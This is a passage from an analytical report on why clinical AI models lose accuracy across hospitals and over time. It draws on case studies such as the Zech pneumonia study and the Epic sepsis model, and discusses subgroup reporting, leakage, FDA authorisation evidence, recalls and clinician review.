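*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration that a model can be less accurate at a new hospital. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 1% of the NIH and Indiana films were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 34% of the Mount Sinai films. This was partly because most Mount Sinai films came from patients too ill to travel to the X-ray department, and partly because the labelling software there counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only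 as a possibility. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from those two places and 0.815 on films from Indiana.

The 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the data. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. In the combined test set, most ill patients came from Mount Sinai and most well ones from NIH. The AUROC is based on comparing each ill patient with each well one, and nearly three quarters of these pairs matched an ill Mount Sinai patient with a well NIH patient. A model could rank all of those pairs correctly by telling the hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues ranked the films by hospital alone, they got an AUROC of 0.861.

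A second network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. But most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, perhaps because each hospital processed or compressed its files differently.

To check that the pneumonia model used such clues, the researchers built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own films but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had just 39 films with pneumonia, so its figures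 are rough. The rise at the original hospitals is much harder to explain by chance, and it shows how a shortcut can improve a model's test results without making it better at finding pneumonia.

Training a model at the hospital that will use it doesn't necessarily prevent this. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their films apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% of films, compared with 33%), so a model could learn to associate one make of machine with the disease. It might then become less accurate when the hospital replaced the machines.

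External validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A model that had learned to find tubes could do well in validation at any hospital that treats the condition this way. It would fail on patients in the emergency department who don't have a tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

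In three of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons, accuracy fell significantly at a new site. In the other two, both in Indiana, it fell slightly, which could have been due to chance. Toma and Yusupov cite later studies that found other models relying on shortcuts. COVID-19 detectors used irrelevant features of the X-ray and failed at new hospitals, and hip-fracture models used facts about the patient and the care process instead of signs of a fracture.

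### Change over time

A model can face new conditions without moving to a new hospital. EuroSCORE's predictions worsened gradually over a decade of heart surgery, but the COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts that version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model would produce at a fixed threshold. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

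The researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy, so this doesn't prove that it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have deserved an alert. But even correct alerts may have been less useful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis and many of the new patients had a virus.

Dutta and colleagues looked for a week-by-week decline in version 2 between March and August 2024 and found none. But a slow decline might not show in five and a half months, and a hospital may keep a model for years.

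### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model's AUROC was only 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but patients developed sepsis in only 843 of those, about one in eight.

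Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's hospital system, includes an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, for the lower accuracy his team found. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the public health agency, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

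The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moving a model to a new hospital, because part of it comes from asking a harder and more useful question. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

Epic had other objections, which Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold cannot explain the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two thirds already missed. The 183 patients are a better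 argument, because they had sepsis, the model flagged them and they had not received antibiotics promptly. But the model produced 6,971 alerts in total, so staff would have had to respond to 38 for each of these patients.

Other tests of version 1 gave very mixed results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments and, like several other teams, found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

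In 2022, Epic released version 2, which combines many small decision trees and which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had switched. They chose a threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

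| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | One large academic centre | One large academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One large safety-net hospital |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
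| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

(A safety-net hospital treats many patients who are poor or have no insurance.)

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same four systems, which all used the same definition of sepsis, so the differences in accuracy were real. Version 2 varied less, but a hospital could still miss many cases by using another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

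The model was weakest at the two academic centres, which treat more complicated patients. More of their sepsis cases also began after admission, when sepsis is harder to predict. Oregon had a higher positive predictive value than MetroHealth despite its lower AUROC, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A hospital therefore can't work out from the AUROC alone what share of its alerts will be right.

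All four systems had retrained the model on their own patients before using it, so the results show how well Epic's method works after local retraining. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how version 2 would perform without retraining. They also measured its accuracy while staff could see its alerts, which may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. That would make the model seem more accurate, but the recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise after the switch, so the effect was probably small. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and still found an AUROC of 0.89 with the same basic definition.

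Accuracy fell when studies counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, cultures or antibiotics. Among the patients their model caught, the median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

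### The schizophrenia trials

In psychiatry, the best-known failure of this kind involved clinical trials, where conditions are much more uniform than in ordinary hospitals. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. For the 1,513 patients with four-week results, they tried to predict whose symptoms would have become mild by then, using 217 items that included symptoms, blood tests and psychiatric history.

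The models' average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.72 on the patients used to build them. Guessing gives 0.50. The average fell to 0.60 on patients held back from the same trial and to 0.54 on patients from a different trial. Only three of the 20 pairings of one trial with another gave a result clearly above chance. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave an average of 0.54.

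Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients in the trials may have been too different, that the trials may not have collected the right data or enough of it, or that outcomes may depend too much on the setting. If the setting is the reason, predictions should be even less accurate in ordinary clinics, which vary more than trials do.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer a simpler explanation: the models had too many inputs for so few patients. Their own models used only 33 items, mostly individual symptom scores, from 18 placebo-controlled trials. Trained on 384 patients, these models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Trained on 4,384, they reached 0.63, and 0.68 on three further trials not used in training. The researchers then added columns of random numbers until they had as many inputs as Chekroud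 and colleagues. In one type of model, balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53, even though the training and test patients came from the same pool of trials. Collins and colleagues' models of injured patients went wrong in a similar way, because chance patterns in useless items looked informative in small samples.

Hieronymus and colleagues also tested directly for differences between trials by leaving out one trial at a time. In 16 of 18 cases, the result was within the range they would expect from random groups of patients. This is strong evidence against blaming the setting, at least for these drugs and this outcome. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* supports this conclusion. Its models, trained on one group of patients with psychosis and tested on another, predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7%.

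The claim that such models do no better than chance on new patients was therefore too pessimistic. But a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 still gets roughly a third of patients wrong, and a model that predicts who will improve may not predict whom a drug will help. In the 18 trials, 36% of patients on antipsychotics reached remission, as did 31% of those on placebo. A model could do fairly well by identifying people who would have improved anyway, which would not help a doctor choose a treatment.

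### Models that held up

Some models do keep most of their accuracy. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* paper on a model that predicts delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in older hospital patients. The model uses the text of clinical notes as well as other data. The model's developers at Mount Sinai Hospital ran it live, without retraining, at Mount Sinai Morningside, where patients were older and differed in ethnicity, length of stay and rates of dementia. The AUROC was 0.94 at the original hospital and 0.91 at the second.

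Positive predictive value was higher at Morningside, at 25.9% compared with 19.4%, perhaps because delirium was more common among its older patients. After the launch there, the monthly share of patients whom staff diagnosed with delirium rose from 9% to 20%. The patients admitted before the launch were older, so age doesn't explain the rise. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025) first described the model at the original hospital in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*. Detection there had risen from 4.4% to 17.2%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Mount Sinai Deploys AI Model to Improve Delirium Detection*. Patients identified there also received lower doses of sedatives.

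Yesil says the result "proves" that models using clinical text can work at separate facilities without local tuning. That goes too far, because the two hospitals belong to the same health system and may well share record software, note templates and training. The measurement may also be biased. At the original hospital, a specially trained team visits patients to whom the software gives high scores. If Morningside works the same way, staff will find more of the delirium among flagged patients and miss more of it among the rest, which makes the model look more accurate. The study also did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

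*Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* reports that a tool from the Mayo Clinic in the US kept its predictive performance in a Swiss hospital, despite differences in patients and in how staff diagnosed delirium. The findings held when the researchers repeated the analysis with only patients whom staff had assessed for delirium at least once a day.

These successes may not be due to more complex models. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), a systematic review of 29 studies, found that complex models did not consistently transfer better than simpler ones. Most of the studies used past records, and only a minority tested a model on patients as they arrived. Delirium models may simply be easier to transfer than others. Age and dementia raise the risk of delirium everywhere, and a model that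 relies mainly on such stable facts is likely to lose less accuracy in a new hospital than one that relies on the timing of laboratory results.

### Whether general-purpose LLMs avoid the problem

General-purpose LLMs are trained on text from a huge number of sources, so they are less likely than a model trained at two hospitals to depend on one hospital's practices. They can also use information about the setting. If a doctor tells an LLM that a feverish patient lives in a region with malaria, the LLM can rank malaria higher among the possible diagnoses, whereas an X-ray classifier usually cannot use this information.

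These advantages have limits. The prevalence formula applies to any test, including an LLM that screens records for sepsis. Clinical notes contain local abbreviations and leave out what staff consider obvious. If a developer replaces the model behind a product, the hospital's earlier test results may no longer apply, even if its patients and records haven't changed.

To find out how well an LLM transfers, researchers would need to give the same version the same instructions and the same kind of task at several hospitals, check its answers against a common standard, and measure how much its error rate varied. In the most relevant test that Toma and Yusupov describe, Hong and colleagues instead gave a single head CT scan to five LLMs that can read images, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for bleeding in the brain, and placed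 it on the wrong side. That mistake could be fatal, because clot-dissolving drugs can help with a blockage but make bleeding worse.

Each LLM then graded all five answers. The LLMs disagreed about what the scan showed, with one describing a recent stroke with swelling and another an old stroke with shrunken tissue. This is a good reason not to rely on one LLM to check another's reading of a scan. Toma and Yusupov conclude that hospitals should prefer specialised, validated software for reading images. That may be right, but a single scan can't show how often LLMs make such mistakes, let alone whether they make more of them at one hospital than another. Several developers have also released stronger models since.

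The delirium model offers some indirect evidence, since it relies partly on written notes and lost little accuracy at a second hospital. But it is a specialised predictor, not a general-purpose LLM. Until someone compares an LLM's accuracy across hospitals, hospitals have little basis for assuming that it will perform as well on their records as it did elsewhere.

### How lost accuracy harms patients

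Out of every 1,000 hospital stays at Michigan, about 66 involved sepsis. Version 1 of the Epic model caught 22 of these, but it missed 44 and raised 159 false alarms, errors that can lead to harm.

Whether the 44 misses cause harm depends on what staff do without an alert, so the same model could be nearly harmless at one hospital and dangerous at another. If nurses keep checking everyone, they will find many of these patients themselves. If the hospital has cut back on those checks because of the software, or if a low score reassures a doctor who was starting to worry, treatment may come later. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality.

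False alarms do harm more gradually. At five minutes each, 159 of them take up about 13 hours of a nurse's time that could have gone to other patients. Some will lead to antibiotics the patient doesn't need, which have side effects and raise the risk of resistant bacteria. The harms differ in other fields. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Patil, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists unnecessary scans, biopsies and anxiety among the effects of false alarms in diagnosis, and delayed treatment of cancer or stroke among the effects of misses.

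False alarms can also lead staff to miss real cases. Abdelqader and colleagues describe software that has already raised three sepsis alerts during a nurse's shift and then pages the nurse at two in the morning about a patient who seems well. After enough nights like this, staff respond more slowly or not at all. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 90% of its alerts, so that they respond to alerts for 54% of cases. If a move to a new hospital doubles the number of false alarms and staff come to act on only half of the alerts, that figure falls to 30%, although the model's sensitivity hasn't changed. A validation study based only on the model's scores would not detect this loss.

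Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts, for example by blocking repeats for eight hours after each one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that this would substantially cut the total at all four of their sites but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Even with version 2, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained about the number of alerts during the first wave of COVID-19.

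## What training data and approval tests leave unchecked

A model that seems to lose accuracy at a new hospital may never have been as accurate as its developers reported. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model reached an AUROC of 0.931 partly because it could distinguish between the two hospitals that its test films came from. Judging such a score requires checking which patients the data cover, where the images or records came from, how people decided on the correct answers, and whether any test patients were also in the training set.

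### Who is in the data

Suppose 200 patients in a test have a disease, 180 from a majority group and 20 from a minority. The software detects the disease in 171 of the 180 (95%) and 9 of the 20 (45%). Its overall sensitivity is 180 out of 200, or 90%. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure, even though the software misses more than half of the minority patients who have the disease. Separate results for each group would reveal the problem, but with only 20 minority patients, the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%.

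Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst result that an average can hide. If *S* is the overall sensitivity and *x* is the subgroup's share of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup is

*S*min = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray reader, had an average sensitivity of 84% across the published studies, in which 47% of patients were women. At that sensitivity, the software would miss 16 of every 100 ill patients. If 47 of those 100 were women and all 16 misses were among them, its sensitivity for women would be only 66% (31 of 47). The 16 misses could also include every ill patient from a group that makes up 14% of patients, in which case its sensitivity for that group would be zero.

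These are limits, not estimates. The formula needs the subgroup's share of *ill* patients, which equals its share of all patients only if the disease is equally common in every group. Nothing suggests that Lunit's misses all fall on one group, but *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review from August 2026, found that several imaging systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups.

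### Whether the answers are right

A model learns to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose radiologists missed 10 of 100 tumours, and a model trained on their reports learns to miss the same kind. If the answers in the test set come from similar reports, the model will appear to find every tumour when it finds only 90%. A better test would use answers from another source, such as biopsies or what happened to the patients later.

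Labels can also accurately record the wrong thing. Abdelqader and colleagues describe software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to predict who would need care, but trained it to predict who would cost the most. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to treatment, so the software gave them lower scores and passed over many who needed help. Testing its cost predictions would not have revealed this, because it predicted costs well.

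Training data can contain more errors for one group of patients than for others. Abdelqader and colleagues note that dermatologists who label skin photographs are less accurate on darker skin. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model that uses those readings would have less accurate information about Black patients, even if the developers had recruited plenty of them.

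### Leakage and easy comparisons

Leakage means that information from the test set reached the model during training. It often happens by accident. A patient in hospital for two weeks may have ten chest X-rays, and a developer who splits the X-rays at random will put some in the training set and others in the test set. The network can then recognise the patient's pacemaker or the shape of the ribs and repeat the label it learned. Splitting the collection by patient prevents this.

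In the most extreme case, the training and test patients are the same people. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) lists a model for predicting severe illness in children. Its developers built it on 105 patients, eight of whom became severely ill, and tested it on the same 105. They reported a perfect F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 1.00, but this is almost no evidence of how well the model would work on other children.

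A test on new patients isn't always fair either. The developers of another model in the review tested it on scans of COVID-19 patients from China and of people without the disease from the United States. The model scored 0.996 on the C index, which is the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no diagnosis. A model could have scored as well by learning only to distinguish Chinese scanners from American ones.

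### How often researchers check

Wynants and colleagues reviewed 66 COVID-19 models from the first months of the pandemic and rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias. They kept updating the review, and according to Abdelqader and colleagues, a later version covered 232 models, almost all with the same rating.

The common faults included unrepresentative comparison patients, too little data for the number of inputs, and vague reporting. A less obvious fault was leaving out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose that by then 10 of 100 patients have died, 30 have gone home and 60 remain. Without the 60, the death rate appears to be 25%. If five of the 60 later die, the true rate is 15%, and a model built on the other 40 patients will overestimate the risk.

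A high risk of bias is a judgement about methods, so it gives a reason to distrust a score but doesn't prove that the model fails. Although all the models for predicting death in the July 2020 update had a high risk of bias in some respect, *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* still tested the more promising ones on new patients.

Research done without the urgency of the pandemic has similar problems. *Machine learning for clinical outcome prediction in cerebrovascular and endovascular neurosurgery*, by Hoffman, Sims and colleagues, reviewed 60 studies of models that predict patients' outcomes after procedures on the brain's blood vessels. *Beyond the Black Box* (Singh, Dangi and Pokharel, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 60 (16.7%) included external validation and that 40 used patients from a single institution. Machine learning beat standard statistical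 models in 33 of the 42 studies that compared them. With so little external validation, most of those 33 results must have come from patients from the same source as the training data, where a flexible model can benefit from patterns specific to that source.

Many studies don't report who the patients were. Siguachi and Williams (2026) found that 84% of 390 clinical AI studies from 2020 and 2021 did not report race or ethnicity. Nearly all of those models were still in research, but reporting is little better for products on sale. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of commercial radiology AI, and only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for any group defined by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. Eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not clearly better than older ones, and manufacturer-funded studies were neither better nor worse than the rest.

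Even researchers who want to report results for subgroups often have too few patients. Walston and colleagues calculate that a fair comparison of a tuberculosis detector's performance in men and women needs about 2,800 people, if the detector has a sensitivity of about 90% and 10% of the population has the disease. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined, 14 may have been too small.

### What the FDA's authorisation requires

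In the US, nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through a regulatory route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. This often means comparing technical features and running tests on stored images, and the law doesn't generally require a new clinical trial. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, so a long chain of products can rest on very little clinical evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) adds that a product its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate.

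Windecker and colleagues read the public FDA documents for 903 AI devices. The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there was none for 218 (24.1%), and did not make clear whether there was one for the other 180. They often did not describe the design of the studies they reported. Only 29% of the studies gave information by sex, and 23% by age.

Two other teams have made similar counts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers an earlier period. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the newest count.

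| | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691 | 903 | 1,357 |
| Authorised by | July 2023 | August 2024 | December 2025 |
| Main source | FDA summaries | FDA summaries | Trial registrations linked from FDA pages |
| Prospective evidence | 53 devices (7.7%) | 53 devices (5.9%) | 34 devices with a registered trial (2.5%) |
| Devices with results on patient outcomes | 3 | Not counted | 3 |

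Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only trials they could link to a device through a public registry, and they acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and companies' private ones. The last column therefore doesn't show that testing has become rarer. Their title also slightly overstates the finding, because "3 actually tested" means three devices for which they found a registered trial with a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. But even if they missed nine out of ten such trials, about 98% of devices would still lack one.

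Not every device needs such a trial. Software that sharpens a scan or measures an organ may affect survival too indirectly for any trial of reasonable size to detect. The lack of basic information in the summaries is harder to excuse. Lin and colleagues found that only 18.4% of them gave the number of test sites (typically four), so it is impossible to tell from the summaries how many devices were tested at more than one hospital. They also found that 95.5% omitted the patients' demographics. Reporting has since improved somewhat, and according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 included race or ethnicity.

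All these figures describe what the public can see. A manufacturer may have given the FDA more than the summary shows, but that doesn't help a hospital choosing between products.

### What recalls can and cannot show

If missing evidence matters, devices with no reported validation should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) tested this using the FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some more than once, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of authorisation.

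A newer analysis makes the link between recalls and a lack of clinical studies look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But product type mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, such as scanners, and 2.1% of software-only products.

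Once Ren and colleagues took such differences into account, they estimated that a typical combined product with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year if it had no clinical study, and 3.7% if it had one. The uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the gap between them. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their stronger result. (The developers of *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that predicts recalls, found that the number of trial patients was its most useful input. They present this as support for Lee and colleagues, but they built the tool on the same data.)

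Recalls are also a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy. The reasons in Lin and colleagues' list include low battery life, scanner noise that could damage hearing, and grease that left marks on head scans. Other faults were more relevant, such as images that appeared the wrong way round. A classifier that misses half the cancers in one group of patients might never prompt a recall, because each miss looks like an ordinary missed cancer unless someone compares the groups. Validation can find this kind of failure, which is a better argument for it than any effect it has on recalls.

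### The Paragon report on "generalization uncertainty"

The Paragon Health Institute is a US think tank that describes its work as "market-based policy reforms" in a press release, *A Safety Proposal for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Its report on imaging devices, *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), defines generalization uncertainty as doubt about whether a device will produce accurate outputs from the data it processes in use, and calls it a genuine threat to patients.

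Coleman points out that a demographically balanced training set doesn't remove this doubt. A neural network learns from edges, textures and contrast, and isn't told the patient's sex or age. If the women in the training set all had similar-looking scans, a woman with unusual anatomy, or one whose hospital has an older scanner, could still get a wrong result. Conversely, software may work well for someone whose group was scarce in the data.

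The report considers three remedies and finds fault with all of them:

- **Independent certification.** An outside body would test each device on new data. It would need images from many kinds of patients and machines, and experts to label them. Coleman expects the cost to fall hardest on rural and poorly funded hospitals, and a certificate could go out of date with the next software update.
- **Assessment of the training data.** This would be cheaper, but it would mainly establish how varied the patients were, which is no guarantee of accuracy.
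- **Review by the doctor.** The doctor would read a description of the training data and decide whether it suits the patient. Coleman doubts that doctors would do this every time, since many don't read drug labels. Manufacturers also treat training data as valuable property, and some may withhold descriptions for fear that critics will shame them over a lack of diversity.

Coleman proposes "Digital Similarity Analysis". Before an AI device reads a scan, separate software would compare the scan with the images used to train and test the device. If the scan looked very different, the software would warn the doctor, who could do without the device, ask for a second check or give the result less weight. Similarity to the test images would count for more, because those were used to measure the device's accuracy. The manufacturer's images would stay private, and the scheme would be voluntary.

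The idea is attractive because it concerns the patient in front of the doctor. But it is still a proposal, and Coleman accepts that researchers would have to work out how different a scan must be to justify a warning. It would also miss several of the faults described above. It would give no warning when a scan closely resembled training images that had the wrong labels, or when an ordinary-looking film was read by a model that had learned to look for chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs. If the scheme is voluntary, companies with the narrowest data may stay out, since they would have the most warnings to explain. The report's case against certification would be stronger if it compared actual costs instead of using descriptions such as "potentially high" and "potentially low".

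### Why LLMs are harder to check

Doctors and patients mostly use general-purpose LLMs without FDA authorisation, so counts of FDA devices provide little information about these models. The same four questions apply to them, but outsiders can answer very few.

Developers of the leading LLMs publish only general descriptions of their training text, so a hospital can't find out how much of it came from current guidelines, old textbooks or internet forums, or which countries' medical practice it reflects. Coleman notes that California now requires developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) to disclose some characteristics of their training data. Such a summary could reveal broad gaps, but it would not let a tester check whether a particular exam question was in the data.

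Many medical benchmarks consist of published questions, which may have been in an LLM's training text along with their answers. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, 60 of which were in the training text. The LLM gets all 60 right, along with 98 of the other 140 (70%). Its score is 158 out of 200, or 79%, which overstates its accuracy on new questions by nine points. Removing exact copies from the training text helps, but a discussion or translation of the same case can also reveal the answer. Testers can avoid most of this problem by writing new questions after the LLM's training has ended, or by using patient records that have never been public. They have to keep those questions private, or the next model may be trained on them.

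Open-ended use causes a different problem. qXR reads only chest X-rays, so a manufacturer can test it on those. An LLM used to summarise charts may also be asked about a child's drug dose, and a good result on the first task is little evidence of how it will do on the second. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded and what was said earlier in the conversation. No test set covers all of this, so a tester has to choose a few uses, and the results apply only to those.

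On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on regulating generative AI medical devices, and it accepted comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier papers on AI devices had not set out a comprehensive regulatory vision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the new paper suggests judging risk partly by how independently a function acts, from giving information to acting autonomously. It contains 26 questions for the public and changes no policy.

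### The cost of waiting for better tests

Those who oppose stricter testing before approval argue that it would keep useful tools from patients. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* warns that misregulation could delay lifesaving innovations or add needless cost, though it accepts that unpredictable devices endanger patients. It proposes low-cost post-approval monitoring of the devices most likely to behave unpredictably. Regulators have shown some sympathy for this argument. The FDA has loosened its rules for decision-support software, and the UK National Commission has proposed staged authorisation.

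Abulibdeh and colleagues want much more testing, but they acknowledge that developers also have a practical objection to trials. Software changes so quickly that the version being tested may be obsolete before the trial ends. Trials are also expensive, and investors and insurers reward a company for getting authorisation whether or not it has shown that patients benefit.

Delay harms patients if the tool works, but the test is meant to establish whether it does. Monitoring after approval can't fully replace testing before it, least of all in small hospitals. Some proposals try to avoid a choice between early access and thorough testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues would require tests on varied stored data before authorisation, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and a trial of at least 2,000 with patient outcomes only afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest authorisations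 that expire unless the manufacturer produces confirming evidence. Either would let patients use a tool while the slowest research continued, but the regulator would have to be willing to withdraw a popular product if the manufacturer didn't provide the evidence.

The argument about delay is much weaker against disclosure. Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 patients among the FDA summaries that gave a sample size. A manufacturer that has tested its software on 300 people can usually look up their ages and sexes, and a table of results by group would take only days to prepare. Many of the groups would be too small for a precise estimate, but a hospital could see that the test had included, say, only four patients over 80.

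## Whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes

Some errors will get past any approval test, and under case-by-case review the clinician has to catch them. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, cautions that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to software over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead a doctor to act on a false alarm, or to stop looking because the software has marked nothing. The opposite tendency, rejecting the software's correct advice, is called algorithmic aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, discusses both as reasons to doubt that people and software will reliably correct each other. Teaching hospital staff only to distrust the software may reduce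 automation bias but increase aversion.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The clinician catches and corrects a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share *o* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first part is the errors that the reviewer lets through, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds.

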